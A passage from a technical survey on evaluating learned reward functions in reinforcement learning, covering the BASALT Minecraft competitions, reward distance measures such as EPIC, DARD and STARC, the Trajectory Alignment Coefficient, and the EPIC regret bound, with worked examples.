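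Choosing which demonstrations to keep can also work without the reward. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each recorded example contributes to a robot policy. The direct approach is to train policies on many random subsets of the data, measure each policy's success rate in the environment, and fit a score for each example by regression. A less demanding version replaces the success rate with the prediction error on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. The researchers tested both on a simulated task of moving an object past a wall, each time keeping the top 10% of a mixed data set. Policies trained on the selected data succeeded about seven times as often as a policy trained on everything, and those selected by prediction error succeeded only marginally less often than those selected by success rate.

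Defenders of the hidden-reward test could reply that real users can also judge performance, for example by watching whether a robot cleaned the table. Hussenot and colleagues accept that people can sometimes supply such a signal, but point out that it may cost too much or carry the judge's biases into the policy. If users will tune by eye, a realistic test could make researchers do the same.

### Four tasks without a reward function

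Shah and colleagues designed BASALT, a competition set in Minecraft, so that nobody had a reward function to consult. They gave entrants four tasks, each described in a short paragraph of English:

- FindCave: explore a plain until you are inside a cave.
- MakeWaterfall: build a waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: build a pen beside a village house and lure a pair of animals into it.
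- BuildVillageHouse: build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

Shah and colleagues chose phrases such as "scenic" and "in the style of the village" because they are easy for people to apply and hard to turn into code. They wanted to recreate the situation in which reward learning and imitation learning are needed. They also wanted the human data to matter, after results such as the one on Hopper, where an agent trained with a constant reward earned a third of the expert's return. That reward encourages an agent to survive, but surviving in Minecraft doesn't produce a waterfall.

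Because no reward could leak, entrants could use any method, including hand-written code, and any human feedback, as long as they didn't extract extra information from the simulator. They could tune their agents by watching them, as a real user could.

To score the agents, the organisers ran them in the same freshly generated worlds and showed a human judge two videos at a time. The judge said which agent had done the task better, or called a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these verdicts into scores. It describes each agent's skill by an estimate and a margin of uncertainty, moves the estimates after each comparison, and moves them further for agents about which it is still uncertain. The organisers then put each task's scores on a common scale,

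normalised score = (score − mean of all agents) / max(standard deviation of all agents, 1)

and averaged over the four tasks. The lower limit of 1 keeps tiny differences from deciding the result on a task where all agents behave alike.

### The 2021 and 2022 competitions

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for every task. These are some of the normalised scores in Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*:

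| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task, and averaged slightly below zero on the other three. The order of the top three is uncertain. TrueSkill's standard deviation for one agent on one task was about 0.7. If the errors are independent, an average over four tasks has a standard deviation of up to 0.35, about three times the gap between first and third place. Shah and colleagues say a second round of judging might have produced a different order, though they are confident the top three were better than the rest.

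Without a reward function, the entrants found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent. The public leaderboard depended on volunteers' comparisons and received too few to help. Its ranking was completely different from the final one. The entrants' difficulty is indirect evidence of how much researchers normally rely on the hidden reward during development.

In 2022 the organisers also gave entrants a large model pretrained on Minecraft videos. Entries nearly doubled, from 271 to 504. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report scores for the leading teams, two expert human players and an agent that acted at random:

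| Agent | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Hand-written scripts with trained image detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | Cloning on top of the pretrained model | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward learned from preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Aimed at a reward learned from preferences | −0.38 |
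| Random | Random actions | −1.35 |

The gap between the best agent and the weaker human was 1.44, larger than the 1.05 gap between that agent and the cloning baseline. The random agent scored far below every other agent, but nobody trained an agent on a trivial reward, so the scores don't show how well an agent could do without human data.

### What human judgement costs and how far to trust it

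The organisers later published the 2022 verdicts as a benchmark, along with 361 hours of human demonstrations. The accompanying paper, *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), reports that 65 paid judges made 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents, which took 273 hours and cost $14,849. That is about $870 per agent, or $218 per agent and task, whereas the original proposal had estimated about $100 per submission. At $218 each, scoring the 13,500 agents of Hussenot and colleagues would cost almost $3 million. The expense is the main drawback of human judging, but it also helps prevent the leak, because nobody can afford to tune thousands of configurations on human verdicts.

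Judges vary in quality. In 2022 the organisers accepted only experienced online workers who passed a test on Minecraft, asked them to justify each verdict in writing, and discarded 417 answers as careless, about 12% of the total. Draws fell from 80% of verdicts in 2021 to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues say the new pool of judges might account for some of the drop. The agents had also improved, so the drop doesn't show that the screening worked.

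Judges' bias is harder to detect than their carelessness. Shah and colleagues accept that judges may overlook what matters or give weight to what doesn't. They consider this acceptable in a competition, where entrants are supposed to satisfy the judges, but say that in real applications somebody would have to check that the judgments track real value. The BEDD judges also answered narrower questions, which help explain their verdicts. GoUp made waterfalls about as reliably as the human players but was worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. An agent can score well on some of these questions by doing little, and Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to score well on causing the least harm.

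Nobody can replicate the scores exactly, because different people won't give identical verdicts on the same videos. Shah and colleagues hope only that a new round of judging would give similar results. The scores are also meaningful only within the group of agents compared. KAIROS scored 0.67 in 2021 and −0.36 in 2022 with a different method, but because its rivals had also changed, the two scores can't show whether its agents got better or worse.

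BEDD addresses this by keeping the opponents fixed. A researcher can record a new agent in the same worlds and have judges compare it with the stored videos, without paying to rank all 17 agents again. But the test worlds are now public, so a careless researcher could tune on them. Milani and colleagues also propose training models to predict the judges' verdicts for quick feedback during development, but they require human judges for the final evaluation. This requirement is important because an automatic judge that costs nothing to run is effectively a reward function, and researchers could tune on it as they do on the hidden reward.

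### Judges see only the policy

Judges score behaviour, so even a perfect panel's scores would combine reward error with optimiser error. NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, ran into this problem. The team trained a reward model on pairs of clips labelled by simple rules instead of people. The rules ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its reward brought no visible improvement, and the team submitted a policy trained by imitation alone. The labels may have contained too little information about the task, as the retrospective suggests, or the optimiser may have failed to use a reasonable reward. The judges never saw a policy trained on that reward, and their scores for one would not have shown which explanation was right.

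BASALT's open rules also allow teams to score highly through hand engineering. KAIROS won in 2021 with a program that switched between hand-written and learned skills, guided by a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. GoUp's scripts won in 2022, while the two teams in the table that worked on learning a reward from preferences finished just below the cloning baseline. The organisers welcomed any method that solved the tasks, and gave separate research prizes to both preference-learning teams. GoUp's agent was the right choice for someone who needs a waterfall. But its lead over KABasalt doesn't show that preferences are a poor source of rewards, because GoUp had scripted much of the behaviour and KABasalt was still struggling to make reinforcement learning work with a large pretrained model.

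## Comparing reward functions directly

On a benchmark, a researcher has both the hidden reward and the learned one, and can measure how far apart the two functions are without training a policy. This avoids confusing reward error with optimiser error. Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance in 2020 and believed it was the first quantitative way to evaluate a reward function without a policy. Several groups have since proposed alternatives.

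### Why squared error and plain correlation fail

The three-state example from the case against the rollout method can serve as a test for each measure. The user values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0, while the learned reward assigns 10 to A, 0 to B and 5 to C. Suppose the agent receives these rewards for entering a state, and γ = 0.9. Suppose also that it can move from any state to any state, including the one it is in, which gives nine possible transitions. A reward distance requires a coverage distribution, which assigns a weight to each transition, and here all nine have the same weight.

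The last two columns of the table show the learned reward after potential shaping, with a potential of 10 for C and 0 for A and B.

| Move into | True reward | Learned reward | Shaped, from A or B | Shaped, from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a good measure should put the learned reward and its shaped version at the same distance from the true reward. Mean squared error gives distances of 16.7 and 87. It also puts the learned reward further from its own shaped version (40.3) than from a reward that disagrees with it about B and C. Rescaling causes a similar problem, since the distance between the true reward and its double is 41.7. The error can also be far too small. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that if ε is tiny, the rewards εR and −εR are almost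 the same numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

Correlation solves the problem of scale. The Pearson correlation ρ does not change when someone multiplies a reward by a positive number or adds a constant to it. Both rewards in the example have a mean of 5. Their deviations from it are (5, 0, −5) and (5, −5, 0), so

ρ = (5 × 5 + 0 × (−5) + (−5) × 0) / (5² + 0² + 5²) = 25 / 50 = 0.5

The Pearson distance turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

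D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The Pearson distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Here the correlation is 0.5, so the distance is √0.25 = 0.5. Shaping the learned reward changes the correlation to −0.22 and the distance to 0.78, although the agent's best behaviour stays the same. The same problem appears in larger environments such as Bouncing Balls, a simulated task in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls. Wulfe and colleagues measured a plain Pearson distance of 0.64 there between the true reward and a shaped copy of it.

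### Correlating the returns of whole episodes

Since an agent maximises its return, correlating returns instead of single rewards seems natural. Researchers had already drawn scatter plots of returns under one reward function against returns under another. Gleave and colleagues turned these plots into a baseline measure, episode-return correlation (ERC), which is the Pearson distance between the returns of sampled episodes under one reward function and their returns under the other.

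In the example, three episodes begin in the same state. In each, the agent enters one of the states and then re-enters it forever. The true returns are 100, 50 and 0, and the learned returns are 100, 0 and 50. The correlation is again 0.5, and so is the distance. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from every return, so it doesn't change the correlation when all episodes start in the same state.

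This no longer holds when start states are random. Suppose that episodes start in A, B or C with equal probability, and that the three behaviours are equally common from each start. If both rewards are shaped with a potential of 1,000 at C, every episode that starts in C loses 1,000 under both rewards. This shared drop is much larger than the disagreement about B and C, so the correlation rises to 0.996 and the distance falls to 0.04. If the potential at C is instead 1,000 for one reward and −1,000 for the other, the distance is almost exactly 1, even though the shaping does not change the optimal policies in either case.

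Gleave and colleagues observed this problem in a simple task in which a point starts at a random position on a line and accelerates left or right. ERC gave a distance of 0.56 between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is zero. Episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps can cause a further error, because shaping then also adds the discounted potential of the final state to the return.

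### EPIC

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the main proposal of Gleave and colleagues, removes shaping from each reward before correlating them. It first replaces every reward R with a canonical version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′) ]

Here, s, a and s′ make up the given transition, S and S′ are random states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. The first two terms in the brackets are therefore the average rewards for leaving s′ and s, respectively, and the last is the average reward over S, A and S′.

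To see why shaping cancels, write Φ̄ for the average potential. Shaping adds the following to the four terms:

- to R(s, a, s′): γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- to γ R(s′, A, S′): γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′)
- to −R(s, A, S′): −γΦ̄ + Φ(s)
- to −γ R(S, A, S′): −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄

These sum to zero for any potential. The second step computes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution, which removes the effect of scale.

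In the example, leaving any state earns 5 on average under the learned reward. The move from A to C earns 5, so its canonical reward is 5 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Under the shaped version the same move earns 14. Leaving A or B now earns 8 on average, leaving C earns −2, and the average over all nine moves is 14/3. The canonical reward is

14 + 0.9 × (−2) − 8 − 0.9 × 14/3 = 14 − 1.8 − 8 − 4.2 = 0

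Shaping doesn't change the canonical rewards for the other eight moves either. The learned reward's canonical form is 5 for entering A, −5 for entering B and 0 for entering C, while the true reward's is 5 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C. The correlation between the two canonical forms is 0.5, and the EPIC distance stays at 0.5.

| Measure | Learned reward | Learned reward, shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 16.7 | 87.0 |
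| Plain Pearson distance | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| EPIC distance | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This learned reward earned a perfect score in the rollout test as long as A was reachable, so the test did not reveal the fault. EPIC also separates the Path and Cliff rewards, giving them a distance of 0.27, although they share an optimal policy on a grid where the agent never slips.

Gleave and colleagues also tested an alternative that searches all shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the version nearest to the other reward. They varied only one reward because, if both can vary, rescaling can shrink both towards zero until they meet. They then divided the distance found by the distance between the zero reward and the fixed one. The result can depend on which reward is varied, and on large tasks the search may miss the nearest version. On the point-on-a-line task, this method took 31 hours to compare a handful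 of rewards and gave a distance of 0.58 for an equivalent pair. EPIC took less than two hours and gave a distance of less than 0.001.

To compute EPIC, the researcher must know γ and be able to evaluate both rewards on any combination of state, action and next state. Gleave and colleagues designed it not to use the dynamics, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. The researcher also has to choose the distributions, and a state with zero probability under all of them doesn't affect the distance.

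### DARD and impossible transitions

Averaging over independent pairs of states means evaluating the reward on moves that can't happen. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward's training data contains no such moves, so its output on them is arbitrary.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment instead:

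C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S′, A, S″) ]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping cancels much as before, and the last step is again the Pearson distance. In the three-state example, where every state can follow every other, random actions make S′ and S″ uniform. DARD then reduces to EPIC and gives 0.5.

On Bouncing Balls the two measures disagree sharply. Wulfe and colleagues computed these distances from the true reward, using transitions from a policy that acts at random:

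| Reward | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, shaped | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, with random noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0.000 |
| Fitted to the shaped reward | 0.690 | 0.028 |
| Fitted in the same way, but on randomly paired states | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 |

The third reward's EPIC distance of 0.690 is close to the 0.71 of two unrelated rewards, even though it fits the data well. The fourth row shows that the impossible moves are responsible, because the EPIC distance fell to 0.014 when the training data included them. Wulfe and colleagues accept that the large distances are partly justified, because two rewards that differ on impossible moves would lead to different behaviour if those moves became possible. The choice between EPIC and DARD therefore depends partly on how much the researcher expects the dynamics to change.

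DARD needs a transition model, which can be learned. On Bouncing Balls, using a learned model changed the distances by at most 0.002. DARD works badly when all the moves available from a state earn almost the same reward, as with a robot that acts in very short time steps and whose reward is its negative distance from a goal. The transformation compares each move with its neighbours, so in these cases it leaves mostly noise.

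Skalse and colleagues criticise how DARD is constructed. Its last term can include impossible moves, because S″ can follow s′ but may not be able to follow S′. In their example, the agent visits three states in a fixed cycle whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible move but differ on impossible ones both give every policy a return of zero, yet DARD puts them at a distance greater than zero.

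### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of distances, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, by three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace R with c(R), which is the same for all rewards that differ only in ways that can't affect any comparison between policies, apart from scale.
2. Normalise: divide c(R) by its size n(c(R)), unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure: compute an ordinary distance m between the two results.

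The first step has to remove more than shaping. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 for the first state and 0 for the second, and another gives 5 for either. The action's expected reward is the same, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, which also includes any change to the reward for an impossible transition. EPIC and DARD do not always remove such changes.

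One canonicalisation that does remove it is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′) ]

S′ follows the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from s of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. In the example, a random policy earns 5 per step, so V is 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 in every state, and the canonical reward for entering a state worth v is v − 50 + 45 = v − 5. The canonical rewards are again (5, 0, −5) and (5, −5, 0). After scaling each to length 1, the straight-line (L₂) distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1, on a scale that goes up to 2. The EPIC distance is half of that. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is always half an L₂ distance between normalised rewards, provided that the coverage distribution matches the one used to canonicalise. The two methods differ in what they remove from the rewards before scaling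 them.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, which is a stricter condition than sharing an optimal policy. The distance also depends on the environment. If A becomes unreachable in the example, the canonical rewards for B and C are (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5). The STARC distance then rises from 1 to its maximum of 2, which fits the disastrous choice the learned reward now leads to. EPIC stays at 0.5 unless the researcher also removes A from its distributions. Researchers who know the dynamics of the environment where the agent will operate can use them in STARC. Those who don't may prefer EPIC because it doesn't depend on the dynamics.

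A constant reward canonicalises to zero and can't be normalised. With the L₂ choices above, it lies at distance 1 from every informative reward, so it is closer to the true reward than an unrelated reward, which lies at 1.41. In this example it is as far from the true reward as the learned reward is. Under EPIC, the correlation with a constant is undefined.

### Estimating a distance from samples

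On small tasks a computer can work out all these distances exactly. On larger ones it has to estimate them, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues tested a STARC metric on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, and got these distances from the true reward:

| Compared reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
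| Second target added, with less weight | 1.26 | – |
| Random function | 1.38 | – |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but one is 0.90 when the true distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too high because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This can't be the whole explanation, since the last estimate is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would account for both errors, because it weakens any correlation and so moves every estimated distance towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Either way, a benchmark could use such estimates to rank learned rewards, but not to show that one of them is correct.

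Estimating VAL also requires a value function, which on a large task means training a neural network. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, call this "somewhat contradictory", because the point of comparing rewards directly was to avoid such computations. They are right that it adds computation, but the policy being evaluated stays fixed, so estimating VAL doesn't require the search for good behaviour that makes a rollout score depend on the optimiser.

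Nyanhongo and colleagues are more concerned with missing data. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of a state and a next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. If the researcher has rewards only for recorded transitions, the averages in EPIC will be wrong. They demonstrated this with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere, shaped by random potentials of up to 20 in either direction. The canonical reward for a given move should be the same in every run. Over 1,000 runs, its standard deviation was zero with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

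The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds four more averages to the canonical form, so that most of the eight terms use moves of a kind found in the data. The effect of shaping still cancels out. This helps when rewards are available only for recorded moves, as in an offline data set. A learned reward is usually a neural network that the researcher can evaluate on any input, so no values are missing, but its outputs on impossible moves may be meaningless. DARD addresses that problem.

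### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The measures so far all need a second reward function for comparison. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose comparing a reward with a ranking of trajectories, which a person can supply. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ, the rank correlation used earlier to compare optimisers, that allows for ties:

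σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. As with τ, a value of 1 means complete agreement. If a true reward exists, its ranking can replace the person's.

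With one trajectory for each state in the example, both rewards rank A above B and A above C, but they rank B and C in opposite orders. So P = 2, Q = 1 and σ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

The coefficient depends only on order, so a reward that values three trajectories at 10, 1 and 0 gets a perfect score even if they are worth 10, 9 and 0. To capture such differences, Muslimani and colleagues also let people rank gambles. In their driving example, the reward gives a safe trip a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, compared with 1 without the gamble.

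Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if and only if the two members of each pair share the same distribution of start states. ERC has the same weakness, though here comparing only trajectories that start alike avoids it. The proof assumes that episodes never end. If each episode in the three-state example stopped after one move from A, the shaped learned reward would give 10 for A, 0 for B and 14 for C, and the coefficient would drop from 1/3 to −1/3.

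People can rank only a few trajectories, so it matters which ones they rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. On a small grid task with food and water, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200. The researchers then asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions on this task. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, the ranking came from the task's own score rather than from a person.

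In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the coefficient on a harder problem, using real human judgements. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, trying to match the preferences of a researcher who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

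The same work turns the coefficient into a training objective. It replaces the count of agreements with the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two trajectories' returns under the reward being trained, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. Once a reward has been trained this way, its coefficient on the same comparisons is no longer independent evidence of quality, and the researcher needs fresh ones.

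### Scoring rewards without training policies

Some recent work reports the coefficient instead of a policy's return. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, presents EARS, which learns a reward without running anything in the environment. One language model plays a stakeholder in the task, another plays a facilitator, and together they write a few measurable features as short programs. EARS then generates synthetic trajectories, each a list of feature totals, collects preferences between pairs of them, and fits a weight for each feature.

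The three test tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient and controlling automated cars on a motorway. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and saved copies of it during training. They used these copies to generate 500 trajectories from a shared start state, then computed the coefficient between the trajectories' rankings under the true and learned rewards. On one version of the insulin task, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description scored 0.27, with a standard error of 0.29 over three runs. EARS scored 0.85, with a standard error of 0.10, when a language model with the same description labelled the preferences.

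They give several reasons for not scoring trained policies. Finding an optimal policy is difficult, and training any policy takes a lot of computation on these tasks, one of which lasts 5,760 steps. They also argue that a policy's return reflects only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest, while the coefficient tests the whole ranking. They aim to produce rewards that match the person's goals, and such rewards aren't necessarily easy to train on.

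These are good reasons to report the coefficient, but the last one also has a drawback. Optimising a learned reward pushes a policy towards the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. The 500 trajectories come from a policy that was being trained on the true reward, so they may contain no example of an agent exploiting a flaw in the learned one. A reward with a loophole like the dead end described earlier could therefore score close to 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do say that the set of trajectories must be large and diverse enough. Adding trajectories from a policy trained on the learned reward would make the test harder, but would bring back the computation needed to train that policy.

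*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports the coefficient as a supplement, alongside scatter plots of learned returns against true returns. Its new method, R4, scored highest of five methods on a walking task (0.72) and a humanoid standing task (0.63). On a running task, R4 scored 0.60, while an older method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88. These scores use trajectories encountered during training. If each method was scored on its own trajectories, that could explain part of the differences, and a common set like the one used for EARS would be a fairer test.

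### When there is no true reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC work best on benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for offline evaluation when data with true rewards are available. Such data are unavailable for most real tasks, and Michaud and colleagues concede that in those cases EPIC alone reveals little about a learned reward's accuracy.

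Gleave and colleagues suggest building a proxy, a stand-in reward fitted to a large amount of human data, and measuring other rewards against it. This is possible because EPIC is a pseudometric. It is symmetric, it obeys the triangle inequality, and it differs from an ordinary metric only in allowing a distance of zero between two different functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defends this allowance on the ground that researchers may want to treat distinct rewards as equivalent. The triangle inequality gives

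D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, proxy) + D(proxy, true)

If the proxy is within 0.1 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.2 from the proxy, the learned reward is between 0.1 and 0.3 from the true reward. Establishing the 0.1 bound still requires evaluating the true reward a limited number of times. The proxy is most useful when the true reward exists but takes a lot of work to evaluate, because the benchmark's creators do that work once and every later user benefits.

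When no true reward is available, researchers can still measure the distances between learned rewards and look for clusters. Gleave and colleagues argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, because several methods have produced similar rewards. This is weaker evidence if the methods share training data, since a gap in the data could cause the same error in all of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues instead inferred rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances to identify which agent a new reward came from. This can work even if the rewards are incorrect, as long as they differ enough between agents to tell them apart.

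Michaud and colleagues instead inspect the learned reward function, using two kinds of saliency map to see which parts of an image affect the reward. One computes the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel, and the other blurs one region at a time and records how much the reward changes. The researcher uses these maps to form a hypothesis, then tests it with counterfactual inputs, which are images edited to distinguish between possible explanations.

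This is how they discovered the faulty grid reward described earlier, which was high whenever no goal block was visible. The true reward depends on where the goal was before the move, but the gradients were large almost only for the image after the move, which suggested this rule. They tested it by adding many goal blocks to one image, and the learned reward was strongly negative, although the true reward was 1.

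Michaud and colleagues also studied rewards fitted to two Atari games. In Breakout, the learned reward was most sensitive to the position of the ball, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits a block. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it was most sensitive to the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, so it doesn't help predict the reward. They advise hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games.

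Inspection shows what a reward responds to, but not how a policy trained on it will behave. When Michaud and colleagues hid the Seaquest score, the learned reward became very noisy, yet a policy trained on it still earned 540 points. A policy trained on the true reward with the score hidden earned 934. Saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important, but multiplying a reward by a hundred doesn't change the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states can. Michaud and colleagues suggest that EPIC could be a starting point for methods that take this into account. Inspection also depends on someone thinking of the right test image, and they warn that finding no fault could create a false sense of security.

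### Methods that have no reward to measure

A reward distance can compare AIRL with preference learning, but not with behavioural cloning, which doesn't learn a reward function. GAIL's discriminator can't serve as the reward function in this comparison either, because in the ideal case it ends up constant, so its correlation with the true reward is undefined.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is slightly more flexible because it needs only an ordering of trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use it to score a model that rates whole trajectories and could not serve as a reward for single steps. A researcher could also rank trajectories by how likely a cloned policy is to produce them. But that ranking would reflect how typical each trajectory is of the demonstrator, so an unusual route to the goal could rank below a more typical trajectory that fails. Like the reward β log π, the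 ranking would only restate the policy. To compare cloning, GAIL, AIRL and preference learning in one table, the researcher still has to measure behaviour.

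## Whether a close reward function yields a good policy

A small distance between the learned and hidden rewards is useful for getting a good agent only if it implies low regret. Gleave and colleagues proved that it does for EPIC, under a condition on the coverage distribution, and tested the link by training policies in a maze. Both the proof and the experiment depend heavily on which transitions the researcher samples.

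### The regret bound for EPIC

Let R be the hidden reward and R̂ the learned one, and let π* and π̂ be optimal policies for them. With G as the true return, the bound is

G(π*) − G(π̂) ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × 1/(1 − γ) × D(R, R̂)

The left side is the reward error, the regret that remains with a perfect optimiser. The terms on the right are:

- D, the EPIC distance, between 0 and 1.
- 1/(1 − γ), the discounted length of an endless episode, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.
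- ‖R‖, the root mean square of the hidden reward over the coverage distribution.
- K, which compares the coverage distribution with the behaviour of the two policies. If either policy makes some transition with probability p at some time step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition weight q, then K must be at least p/q.

The factor of 16 is 2 × 2 × 4. The EPIC distance D is half the root-mean-square difference between the two canonical rewards after scaling, so their average absolute difference is at most 2D. Multiplying by K and 1/(1 − γ) bounds the difference between a policy's returns under the two rewards over an episode. Regret involves two such differences, which gives the second 2. Converting back from the canonical reward to the original multiplies the bound by at most 4, because the canonical form adds three averages to the reward and none of them has a larger root mean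 square than the reward.

The three-state example from the previous section shows how loose the bound can be. The true reward is 10, 5 or 0 for entering A, B or C, so its root mean square is 6.45. All nine transitions have weight 1/9, and the best policy goes to A and stays there, so K is 9. With γ = 0.9 and an EPIC distance of 0.5, the bound is

16 × 9 × 6.45 × 10 × 0.5 ≈ 4,650

No policy in this example can lose more than 100. The actual regret is zero if A is reachable and 50 if it is blocked. Stopping the proof before the step that introduces the factor of 4 gives a tighter bound of 735, which is still too high to be informative. The published bound falls below 100 only if the distance is below 0.011.

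The bound is more useful for showing that regret must shrink to zero as the distance does than for the numerical limits it gives. This result holds in every environment that has the same states, actions and discount factor and for which a finite K exists. Measuring a policy's return in one environment gives no such guarantee for others.

### What K requires of the coverage distribution

K grows quickly with the size of the task. With uniform coverage, it can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 50,000 on a 10 by 10 grid with five actions. If the hidden reward is 1 for entering one goal cell and 0 otherwise, its root mean square is 0.1, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is 8,000,000 times the distance. Since no return exceeds 100, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.0000125. When Gleave and colleagues estimated the distance from a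 reward to itself in their maze, sampling error alone produced estimates between 0.00004 and 0.00006.

Leaving out impossible moves loosens the requirement on the distance. If every action on the grid has only one possible outcome, only 500 combinations of state, action and next state can occur. Covering those uniformly reduces K to 500, so the distance needs to be below 0.00125. But the proof relies on the form of EPIC that requires coverage to match the distribution used to canonicalise, as Skalse and colleagues showed. That distribution includes impossible moves. A researcher who computes EPIC on real rollouts gets a more relevant number, but the published proof doesn't strictly apply to it.

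If the coverage distribution gives zero weight to a transition that either optimal policy makes, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. One of those policies is optimal for the learned reward, and its transitions are unknown until someone optimises that reward, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Broad coverage also limits the effect of a single wrong output. On the grid with uniform distributions, an error of size λ on one transition changes the correction for shaping by at most about 0.002λ anywhere.

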